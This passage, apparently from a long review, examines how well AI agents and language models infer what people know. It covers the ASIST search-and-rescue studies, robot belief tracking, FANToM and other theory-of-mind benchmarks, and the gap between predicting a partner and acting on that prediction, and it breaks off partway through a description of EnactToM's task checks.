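Soares and colleagues estimated the real model's probabilities from recorded games instead of assuming the 80%. The model also has to consider the team's common legend. If the players have agreed aloud that 2 means a victim, all three will use 2 for victims, and their markers will give no evidence of who received which legend. In one game that Soares and colleagues describe, player 1 marked victims with a 2 shortly after the third minute. ToMCAT had little data on this player, and at first it changed its estimate of the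 team's legend and moved its estimate of player 1's legend in the wrong direction. It corrected itself as player 1 placed more markers and player 3 used them with the opposite meanings.

Soares and colleagues first tested ToMCAT by cross-validation. They divided 52 games into five groups, trained the agent on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test set. The agent picked the right player 65% of the time, or in about 34 games. Random guessing would average 17, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

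They then ran it on 12 more games that human observers had also judged. ToMCAT got five of the twelve right, an accuracy of 0.41. The three observers' combined votes got four right, an accuracy of 0.33, which is what guessing would give on average.

Twelve games are too few to show much. A program that picked a player at random would get five or more right in about 37% of such tests, and ToMCAT would have needed eight correct answers to rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard. An agent whose real accuracy was 65% would get five or fewer right only about 8% of the time, which is weak evidence that ToMCAT does worse on new games than the cross-validation suggested. Soares and colleagues correctly call its results comparable to those of human observers, but those observers scored only at chance.

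The agent made most of its mistakes in games where players barely used the markers or used them for something else. One player used markers numbered 2 to keep track of rubble that needed clearing. ToMCAT had no category for this, and since there were no victims nearby, it treated the markers as evidence of the odd legend. Other players put down the wrong marker and immediately replaced it. If players place no markers, the probabilities stay at one third each. The players talked over a voice channel throughout and may well have discussed what the numbers meant, but this version of ToMCAT did not use their speech.

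An agent that learns about people only from their behaviour has this trouble whenever they are inactive. The developer does nothing during her meeting, so her agent can't infer from her behaviour that she has missed the switch to the new table, and has to reason from what she has had a chance to see. ToMCAT did a little of this when it tracked each player's field of view, but it used that information to interpret the markers and didn't keep a list of what each player had missed.

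The voice channel can also make the ground truth out of date. A team that discovers the mix-up can settle on one meaning, and then the third player no longer has a false belief, but naming that player is still scored as correct. This is one reason Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission. By the second, teams were likely to carry over a meaning they had already agreed on, so nobody could tell from their markers who had started with which legend. To help, an agent would need to know who is mistaken now, and the record of who received which legend doesn't show that.

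### Six agents against human observers

ToMCAT came from the University of Arizona, one of six groups whose agents the programme evaluated on the same data. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared all six with human observers on 24 games that the developers had not been able to train on. Agents and observers had to predict the team's final score, infer which version of an incomplete map each player had, infer who had which marker legend, and predict whether the player whose legend differed from the others' would enter a room that a teammate had marked.

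The last task is the false-belief test in a new setting. Someone who knows only that the room is empty would predict that nobody goes in. Knowing that the third player reads a 1 as "regular victim here" helps to predict that this player will go in.

The human observers beat every agent on every task. The agents mostly did better than guessing, and no agent was best throughout. They came closest to the observers when predicting the score and identifying the maps, and were further behind on the two tasks that involved false beliefs. Their accuracy on the legends improved during a mission as they saw more markers, but their accuracy on the maps didn't reliably improve, apparently because many players ignored their maps and so did nothing to reveal which one they had.

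This reverses the result of the first study, perhaps partly because people and software received different data. In the second study, the observers' video included all three players' screens and their conversation, while the agents worked mainly from the game's messages. Neither study gave people and software the same information, so we can't tell from either which is better at inferring what a person doesn't know. Twenty-four games is also a small set, but the second study's result still makes ToMCAT's result against its own observers look less impressive.

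### From inference to advice

In the third study, the agents had to give advice. Each team of three had an adviser that could send text messages to one player, two players or the whole team. The results were disappointing for human advisers as well as for software. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that, across the whole set of experiments, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams with none.

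Their own agent advised 13 teams, which had the lowest mission scores of all. These teams had also tended to score lower on tests of game skill beforehand, and the agent sent fewer messages than any other adviser. It received summary measures of teamwork, such as effort, anxiety and the number of unanswered requests, and chose messages that its designers expected to improve those measures. It had no model of the search task or of individual players' beliefs about it.

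Two of the agent's messages dealt with nearly the same problem but had very different results. When one player had ignored several requests from a teammate, the agent pointed this out, and players ignored fewer requests afterwards in 12 of 18 games. When a player had at least five unanswered requests in total, the agent suggested that somebody help, and such backlogs became less frequent in only 2 of 20 games. Some of the improvement after the first message might have happened anyway, because the agent sent it when ignored requests had accumulated. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that the second message may have been unrelated to the teams' goals.

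Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages of all six agents by content and compared them with the teams' results:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 3.2% | +0.32 |
| Update on the mission's status | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. These results are only correlations, so they don't show that agents should tell people facts and stop cheering, though that may be good advice. The agents differed in many ways besides the messages they sent, and their teams differed too.

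In one information message, an agent suggested that a player tell the others about a shortcut, beginning with "If our teammates do not yet know". Williams and colleagues note that the agents could observe every action and every player's field of view. With that information, the agent could at least have estimated who had seen the shortcut and written only to those who hadn't. Instead it left the player to find out who knew. Another message came closer to using a partner model. It told a player that they had just left a room unmarked although there was a critical victim inside, which the others could not have known from the door.

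Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on the programme, looks back on it and its 1,160 games in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*. He calls the agents' ability to give the right information at the right time "a bit limited". These systems predate today's language models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents could do. But it is still just as hard to establish what the players knew.

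### Asking the players

Experimenters who control what people are told can establish a few facts about what those people know, but they have to ask to learn more. In *MindCraft* (2021), Cristian-Paul Bara and colleagues had pairs of people build things together in Minecraft while communicating by chat. Each player had only part of the knowledge needed. During the game, the researchers asked each player about the partner, including whether the partner knew how to make a particular item. They could then compare each player's estimate of the partner's knowledge with what the partner had been given, a comparison that most work on teams lacks. The study also shows how well people judge a partner's knowledge while doing the task themselves, whereas the ASIST observers watched from outside.

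*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) tested whether software could estimate what a person knows. People played a cooking game with a robot partner, in kitchens where they could see only the area in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game stopped for a SAGAT-style freeze probe, and players answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The researchers then replayed each game and had software predict the player's answers.

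The software kept a map of where the robot had seen each object, and a second map of only the objects the player should also have seen. Kolb and Feigh tried two methods of predicting the players' answers from the second map, hand-written rules and the language model GPT-4. Each method's predictions matched the players' actual answers roughly 50–75% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well as the rules, and perhaps slightly better when the robot could see the whole kitchen. Restricting the robot's view made surprisingly little difference to the rules' accuracy.

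Kolb and Feigh found that players' answers matched the true state of the kitchen about 60–80% of the time. A program that ignored the player and always predicted the correct answer would therefore have agreed with the players about that often. When the robot had a full view, the rules' scores against the players' answers were almost identical to the players' scores against the truth, so keeping track of what the player had seen added almost nothing.

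Kolb and Feigh's explanation is that players usually saw important changes soon after they happened, but didn't always remember them. Their software modeled what the player could see but not what the player would forget. As in Dennett's chocolate example, the informative questions are the ones the person gets wrong.

Kolb and Feigh also excluded people who answered no questions correctly or failed to cook any soup, and analysed 30 of the 42 people they recruited. This is a sensible way to exclude people who were not trying, but it may also have removed some who were trying and were badly confused, the people an agent would most need to understand.

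### A tidy house and a party

Two years later, in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved from a flat game board to a simulated house with a robot that sees through a camera. A person leaves the house tidy, and someone moves most of the objects while they are out. The person then returns and walks through the rooms with the robot following. This is very like the developer's meeting, except that she can't walk around to see what has changed.

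The robot again keeps two maps, one of where it thinks objects are and one of where it thinks the person believes they are. When the person comes into view, the robot estimates which way they are facing and what they must have passed since it last saw them, and updates the second map. To compare two maps, the researchers pair objects of the same kind so that the total distance between pairs is as short as possible, then divide that total by the number of objects. If a person thinks the only mug is in the kitchen when it is 4 metres away on the sofa, and is right about the only book, the average error is 2 metres.

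Kolb and colleagues calculate this distance for three pairs of maps:

- the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs, and those beliefs
- the person's beliefs, and the true locations
- the robot's own map, and the true locations.

Scoring an agent requires this separation between *b̂*, *b* and *s*. In the main test, the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs was off by about 0.36 metres per object, much less than the person's own error about the house. Some of the 0.36 metres came from simulator faults, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nobody had moved anything.

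The experiment's weakness is that the person was also simulated. The simulated person noticed everything in view, forgot nothing, and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot. In the cooking game, the software had failed to capture real players' memory and understanding, and this experiment removed that difficulty. The researchers also tried the system on a real robot, but they measured its accuracy only in simulation. They say nobody has yet collected real people's answers to situation awareness questions in a realistic home or workplace.

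The robot's use of its estimate is more directly useful. It listed the objects that the person was wrong about, according to its estimate, and used a language model to pick out those that mattered for the person's task, such as washing the dishes. When the model assessed the objects one at a time and reasoned about each, 77% of those it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. When it assessed the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of those it chose were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect people to dislike wrong suggestions more than missing ones. That seems right for misplaced dishes, but a developer whose email alert is off would probably put up with a few irrelevant remarks to hear about it.

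Other recent work on human-robot teams tries to describe how a person's awareness changes over time. The Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance*, a University of Michigan project that ended in mid-2025, treats awareness as a quantity that rises as information arrives, fades with time and can drop suddenly when the surroundings change. It also studies how much information a team member needs and when more becomes harmful. *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, distinguishes five ways a person's awareness can differ from what the job requires. It can come late, fade, be wrong, be incomplete or be excessive. The developer's belief about the live table is wrong, and her knowledge of the alert is incomplete. If her agent recited every step of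 the move, her awareness would be excessive, which CSIRO associates with unnecessary mental load and fatigue.

### Reading beliefs from a conversation

Much of what people know about each other's work comes from talking, which ToMCAT did not use. Language models can read transcripts of conversations. Matthias Scheutz, whose earlier framework for robots had no check against what the human teammate knew, has since tested whether language models can infer people's beliefs from them (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*). The study used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. The searcher walked through the rooms while the director gave instructions over an audio link, using a map that the experimenters had deliberately left incomplete.

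The researchers chose six conversations, with 1,142 utterances in all. After each utterance, an annotator had to record any change in what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do, and in what each thought the other believed. Two students did this from the transcript alone and resolved their disagreements. They then did it again with video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen, and this second version served as ground truth. Three language models, OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Google's Gemma, worked from the transcript alone. A model judge compared each set of annotations with the ground truth and counted four kinds of mismatch. The totals below come from adding up the counts for each conversation:

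| Mismatch | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | Students, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between the two people's beliefs | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| False belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Belief without support in the ground truth | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Missing update | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

Taken at face value, the totals put two of the models ahead of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 far behind all the others. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz think Claude's total is mostly due to its tendency to add plausible beliefs that nothing in the conversation supports.

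However, the comparison is unreliable because each language model judged its own annotations, and Claude judged the students'. The researchers checked one conversation by hand and found that 88% of the mismatches reported for o3-mini were real, but only 52% of those reported for the students. Counting only the confirmed mismatches in that conversation changes the order. The students had the fewest, with 98, followed by Gemma with 147, o3-mini with 155 and Claude with 383. The check didn't measure how many mismatches each judge overlooked, though. Gemma reported only one missing update in 1,142 utterances, which could mean that it recorded nearly everything or that it was bad at noticing its own gaps.

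The contradiction category is also odd, because a judge could count a correct annotation as an error. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define a contradiction as a case where the annotations give the searcher and the director opposing beliefs about the same thing. But the searcher can see the rooms and the director can't, so they will sometimes disagree. If the director thinks the green box is in room 2 and the searcher has just found it in room 3, a good annotator should record both beliefs.

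No one asked the searcher or the director what they believed, so the ground truth is what two students concluded from the video. A head camera shows what was in front of the searcher, but not what the searcher noticed. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The more lasting finding is probably that even the students, who understood the task, made many mistakes when they had only the words. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because the searcher saw and did things that neither the searcher nor the director mentioned.

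## Do language models keep track of who missed what in a conversation?

The students who annotated the building search had to infer what two real people believed, and nobody checked with those people. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the conversation. If a character leaves before a fact comes up and nobody repeats it afterwards, that character doesn't know it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 256 invented conversations of this kind. Of the question-and-answer tests, it is the closest to the developer's missed update.

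### Five kinds of question about one missed fact

In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, but nobody tells her the breed. A model reads the transcript and answers three kinds of question:

- *Belief* questions ask what someone thinks, such as what breed Kailey would think the dog is.
- *Answerability* questions ask who could correctly answer a factual question, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model has to find the answer itself before it can work out who knows it.
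- *Information access* questions give the model the fact and ask who knows it.

For the belief question, the model chooses between two options. It answers each of the other two in two formats, once by listing everyone who knows and once by saying yes or no for each character. That makes five types in all. The "All" score is the percentage of question sets in which the model gets everything right. Suppose a model answers like this:

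| Type | Question | Model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think the dog is? | She doesn't know | yes |
| Answerability, list | Who can say what breed the dog is? | Linda, David, Sally | yes |
| Answerability, yes/no | Can Kailey say what breed it is? | No | yes |
| Information access, list | The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally, Kailey | no |
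| Information access, yes/no | Does Kailey know this? | No | yes |

The model got four out of five questions right, but the set counts as a failure. All five answers depend on who was there when the breed came up, so a model that had tracked this should get them all right. This one listed Kailey among the people who know the breed, then answered that she doesn't know it. Kim and colleagues call such partial success *illusory* theory of mind.

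By design, the wrong answers also share more words with the transcript than the right ones do. A model that finds the passage about the dog and repeats it will answer "golden retriever", which is an example of the perspective leakage described earlier.

### Scores in 2023 and 2026

| | "All" score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step (2023) | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, a small model trained on other FANToM conversations (2023) | 53.7 |
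| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 67.4 |
| Computer science students (2023) | 87.5 |

The models of 2023 did very badly, even though they could follow the conversations. An earlier version of GPT-4 was the best at answering plain factual questions about them, yet its "All" score was 0.6. GPT-4 also did worse with longer text, scoring 12.3 on excerpts of about 14 turns but only 4.5 on whole conversations. The whole conversations average about 25 turns, which is still far shorter than the log of an afternoon's work.

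The 2026 figure comes from Lukas Frei, who re-ran the test on 174 of its 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of lengths and kinds of belief. Frei had a small language model grade the answers, because the original method relied on keywords and similarity to the correct answer, which can misjudge free text. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. Because the sample and the grader both changed, the rise from 12.3 to 67.4 is not an exact measure of progress. Current models also usually reason before they answer, so 26.6 is probably the fairer starting point, but the improvement is still large.

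The gap between GPT-5.5 and the students is harder to interpret. Eleven students answered a total of 32 sets and got 28 completely right. With so few sets, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 96%. The students also had fewer chances to make a mistake, because Kim and colleagues left out the yes/no questions, which they considered redundant for people. A student gave about three answers per set, while a model gives around ten. A model that got each of ten answers right 96% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only 66% of sets.

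This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models in Frei's re-run also scored lower than the students on the answerability and information access questions taken separately. The students' mistakes were also less scattered. They got 94% of the belief questions right and 91% of each kind of list, so if their errors had fallen at random, they would have passed about 77% of sets instead of 87.5%. When they misunderstood a conversation, they tended to get several of its questions wrong, as one would expect of people who form a single picture of who knows what.

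Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have come out since, but none seems to have a published "All" score. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or cheap, on 1,805 two-option FANToM questions in October. GPT-5.6-Luna got 72.2% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.8%, while GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, got 77.6%. These are scores for single questions on which guessing would give 50%, so they can't be compared with the "All" scores. The models also had to reply with just an option's label, which may have disadvantaged those that benefit from reasoning.

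### Why lists are harder, and how models get them wrong

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 90 on the yes/no version of FANToM's information access question and 36 on the list version, although both are about who knows the same fact. Part of this gap is expected, because a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time, while four characters can form sixteen different lists and FANToM gives no credit for a nearly correct one. A model that judged each of four characters correctly 90% of the time would get about 66% of lists right.

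That is still well above 36%, so the difference must have another cause. The yes/no question probably helps by naming a character, which prompts the model to check where that character was. The list question requires the model to do this for everyone without a reminder. Frei's results fit this explanation, since the newer models also did much better when the question supplied concrete options. The developer's agent has a harder problem, because it has to come up with the question "Does she know that the alert is off?" without anyone asking it.

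Frei describes two patterns in the remaining errors. In the first, a model treats the group as if everyone had been there throughout. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel arrives afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed he knew about it because Josue had told the group. In the second, a model doesn't credit people with knowledge unless the transcript confirms it. Cash is present when Tatianna tells the group how she used her hardships to help others, and he hears Jada praise her for it. GPT-5.5 still required an explicit statement before revising its account of what Cash believed. Requiring this confirmation led models to leave people off lists.

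Kim and colleagues had already seen a hint of the second pattern in 2023. Most of the models' wrong lists included someone who didn't know the fact. Telling the models to think step by step reduced that error, but it made most of them leave out someone who did know more often. An agent that makes the first error would not tell the developer about the new live table, while one that makes the second would keep telling her things she has already heard.

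But the caution behind the second error, which FANToM penalizes, may sometimes help a model at work. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), which annotates FANToM's conversations with who perceived what, assumes that a character perceives every remark between joining and leaving. This assumption makes sense for a script, but real listeners often misunderstand what they hear.

### Knowledge that a character could not have

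FANToM's questions are explicitly about who knows what, so a model can tell that knowledge matters. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this hint. In one of its stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who runs into the brush and stops beside a badly injured person. Mark calls him, but Rufus doesn't bring the stick back. The model has to choose whether Mark will next look for Rufus or call 911 to save the injured person. The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he can't see the person.

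There are 500 such questions about next actions, on stories that average 93 words. In a second task, the model reads a longer story and judges whether any character uses knowledge they couldn't have. Half of the 1,000 stories contain such a flaw. In one, a girl privately thinks of her chores for an old woman as "secret witch training", and a duke later repeats the phrase although nobody has told him. A human reader caught this, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 found nothing wrong.

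| | Next action correct | Stories judged correctly | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% | 93% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% | 28% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 68% | 88% | 48% |
| People | 92% | 76% | 82% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. The last two columns show that models with similar totals can make opposite errors. GPT-5.4 accepts nearly every story, while Gemini 3 Pro objects to most of them, including the sound ones. The human figures come from only two people and 50 questions per task, so the humans' eight-point lead over Claude in judging stories could be due to chance, but their lead in predicting actions is too large for chance to explain.

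The models did much better when Yang and colleagues told them to pay attention to what each character knew. On average, this added 14.8 percentage points to the first task and 12.6 to the second, and the best model reached 85% on next actions. Story length was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers highlighted both the flawed event and the passage that was the source of the knowledge, GPT-5.4's score for locating the flaw rose from 0.12 to 0.30 (1 means marking exactly the right words). Also telling it to check the character's knowledge raised the score to 0.61. Much of the weakness therefore seems to be that models don't check what characters know unless told to, which is related to the gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them.

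The next-action task has a design problem, however. The right answer is always what the character would do *without* the knowledge, so a model could score 100% by assuming that everyone is ignorant. Telling models to attend to knowledge may have pushed some of them towards this shortcut. The second task is less vulnerable to it because half of the stories are sound, and the same advice helped there too. A model may also choose "call 911" because it expects an injured person in a story to matter to the plot. But people also know how stories work, and they rarely chose that answer.

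### Surface cues

A test can overstate a model's ability if the model can pass it by using a shortcut. The standard comparison is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching him. Shapira, Levy and colleagues, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested language models on six tasks and found some theory of mind abilities, but these were "far from being robust".

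Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, shows what a lack of robustness looks like. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 handled false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she reads the label and believes it. GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then changed details that should have changed the answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave to Sam believing in the chocolate:

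- the bag is transparent: 95%
- Sam cannot read: 98%
- a friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn: 97%
- Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself: 87%.

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket. It seems to have learned that characters in such stories expect things to be where they used to be, regardless of who moved them. Ullman also corrected one of his own results, because an accidental double space in the prompt had flipped the model's answer.

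Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a model's average score. If a program answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good argument about whether a model has a general ability, and it supports strict measures like the "All" score. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to use an agent, who also needs to know how often the agent fails in the situations that come up at work.

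Some of these failures may come from gaps in common sense rather than a misunderstanding of beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could make this mistake and still understand that beliefs depend on what people see. The difference would hardly matter to the developer, since her agent would be wrong about what she knew in either case.

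Newer models are less fragile. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new variations based on Ullman's principles, in case the published ones were in the models' training data. Models trained to reason before answering handled changes of this kind better. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, which is what matters for measurement, rather than acquiring a new kind of reasoning about minds.

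FANToM partly guards against surface cues, because its wrong answers share more words with the text than its right ones do, and a model's answers across five question types have to be consistent. But its conversations have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. This could have inflated GPT-5.5's score of 67.4, but it can't explain why the model failed the other third of the sets.

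A model might also answer correctly without working out what anyone believes. *OmniToM* (2026) addresses this by having models reconstruct the beliefs in a story and scoring the reconstruction. GPT-5 scored roughly 86 to 90 out of 100 at labelling beliefs in false-belief stories. An agent would be easier to check in the same way if it had to write down what it thinks the developer believes.

### Disputable answer keys

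Some of the failures in Frei's re-run may be mistakes in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key he doesn't, since Nina wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he does, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good as the key's.

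Mix-ups like this are not surprising, because language models wrote the test. A model from 2022 wrote the conversations, following instructions about who should leave and return, and GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers. Crowd workers checked the belief answers, and the researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets the workers marked as wrong, but the Nina case remained in the test.

Even one of the examples that Kim and colleagues print has a debatable answer. Anna says that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina misses this, then returns and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music. One could equally say that Gina doesn't know how Anna got through those workouts. A model choosing between the two answer options would still pick the right one, but the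 example shows how hard it is to specify a belief that nobody has expressed.

Nobody has counted the faulty keys that remain, so it is unclear how high a perfect model would score. The students were graded against the same kind of key and probably lost points to errors in it too, so those errors can't easily account for the whole gap. Faulty keys matter more as models improve, because a growing share of the answers marked wrong will be right. When a reader raised this problem, Frei suggested that such tests may need to evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In the Nina case, a grader who read the reasoning would see that the model had kept track of who was in the room and had noticed the mistaken greeting.

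### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

In FANToM, the model reads the whole conversation, including the parts each character missed. This is partly deliberate, because the model has to know something the character doesn't, as in the false-belief test. The developer's agent is in the same position with the live table.

In other ways the reader's position is easier. Characters announce when they leave for coffee and when they return, while the developer's agent may see only that a channel hasn't been opened. The reader can also be sure that it has the whole conversation, whereas a colleague might have mentioned the switch to the developer in the corridor. The characters have just met and are making small talk, so the reader doesn't have to allow for anything they knew beforehand. The reader also has no part in what happens, whereas the agent caused most of the changes that the developer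 missed and itself overlooked one of them, the dead alert.

A low score on FANToM is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that loses track of who was present even with the full transcript will probably do no better with half of it. A model that passed every set would have shown it can work out who missed what from a complete record, but it would still be untested on the incomplete records that agents usually have.

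## Do agents act on what others know, or only answer questions about it?

A model taking the FANToM test answers questions about a conversation it isn't part of. The developer's agent has to choose between mentioning the alert, running the check on the new table, and leaving her alone. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory of mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind. An agent also needs functional theory of mind, which they define as adapting its own actions to its particular partner. When psychologists test people, they can usually assume that someone who can predict what a partner will do will also act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues think this assumption can't be made about language models. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat and colleagues call the difference between predicting and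 acting on the prediction the *knowing-doing gap*.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

The evidence comes from very simple games. In one, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. The model should detect this after a few rounds and win nearly all the rest. Riemer and colleagues had models predict the partner's next move and also choose their own. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted correctly 96.8% of the time but played little better than random.

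They scored the models' play by *regret*, the reward a model misses by not making the best reply. If *r\**<sub>t</sub> is the reward for the best reply in round *t* and *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward the model earned, then

regret = Σ (*r\**<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>).

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply wins every round, so a model with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses earns 40 points out of a possible 100, and its regret is 60, or 0.6 per round. Random play earns about zero, so its regret is about 1 per round.

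| | Predictions correct | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps a table of results | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), a reasoning model | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Mixing the three moves evenly is sensible against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it misses most of the available points against someone who always plays rock.

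Riemer and colleagues tested whether the models made good predictions but didn't have them at hand when they chose a move. They put Mixtral's prediction into the prompt, and its regret did not improve. They also told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what its partner was about to play. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when they stressed that it should maximise its reward. They suspect that the long record of earlier rounds made it harder for the models to reason.

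The reasoning model in the last row, by contrast, played almost perfectly but predicted badly, so it would have done much worse by following its own predictions. In these tests, accurate predictions were neither necessary nor sufficient for good play. The model did badly, though, at rock, paper, scissors against a partner whose moves depended on earlier moves (a regret of 0.906).

However, these games barely test whether an agent knows what its partner knows. A partner that always plays rock has no false beliefs and has missed nothing, and the program that beat most of the models only kept a table. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent achieves and don't require an explicit model of anyone's mind. But an agent could adapt perfectly to the developer's habits this way and still not notice that she has missed the switch to the new table.

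### What questions are good for

Riemer and colleagues discuss several objections, including that some users only want answers. A manager who asks a model which of her staff have missed an announcement, and then writes to them herself, needs only correct answers from the model. Riemer and colleagues agree, but reply that people also use test scores to decide how much freedom to give an agent, and that scores for answering questions are a poor guide to that decision.

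A better defence of questions is that they help find out what went wrong. If the developer's agent runs the check on the old table, it may have thought she knew about the switch, known she didn't and followed her words anyway, or lost track of which table is live. The action looks the same in each case, but the repair is different. Adding more tests of either kind won't settle whether models have theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, observe that the growing number of benchmarks has not brought agreement, and trace much of the dispute to how researchers define the ability.

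Questions still have a drawback, because asking a model what someone knows prompts it to think about that person's mind. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into deciding whether and how deeply to think about someone's mind, and then drawing the right inference. They find that many benchmarks test only the inference. It therefore makes sense to test acting and answering on the same task.

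### Three hundred household tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act on what others know by putting them in teams, usually of three, in a simulated house. Each team has to get the house into a certain state, such as a bowl on a particular table and the fridge open. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the 300 tasks, it can write only to certain teammates. In half of the tasks, agents also have private aims that compete for their time.

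The goals include statements about knowledge. *K*<sub>a</sub>(*φ*) means that agent *a* knows the fact *φ*, because it observed it or because someone told it. These statements can be nested. With the dead alert as the fact, they would look like this:

| Depth | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *φ* | The alert is off |
| 1 | *K*<sub>a</sub>(*φ*) | The agent knows that the alert is off |
| 2 | *K*<sub>a</sub>(*K*<sub>b</sub>(*φ*)) | The agent knows that the developer knows this |
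| 3 | *K*<sub>a</sub>(*K*<sub>b</sub>(*K*<sub>c</sub>(*φ*))) | The agent knows that the developer knows that her colleague knows this |

At depth 1, an agent has to notice that it lacks a fact and find it out. At depth 2, it has to notice what its partner lacks. Depth 3 matters when, for instance, the developer is about to spend an hour investigating the dead alert because she doesn't know that her colleague has already seen it. Juneja and colleagues stop at depth 3 because deeper chains are hard even for people. Of their tasks, 112 have depth 1, 79 have depth 2 and 109 have depth 3, so in over a third of them agents only have to fill gaps in their own knowledge.

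A coding agent writes the tasks, and each must pass several checks:

1. A program confirms that every object in the goal exists and that the knowledge statements have the requested depth.
2. Planning software looks for a solution. It treats "agent *b* knows *φ*" as a box to tick, which *b* can tick by being in the right room or a teammate can tick by spending a message. If the software finds a sequence of steps that reaches the goal, the task is solvable.
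3. Two language models grade the task, for instance on whether it needs every agent.
4. Agents attempt the task with all private information revealed to everyone. If they still fail, the trouble lies in moving around the house, and the generator rejects the task.

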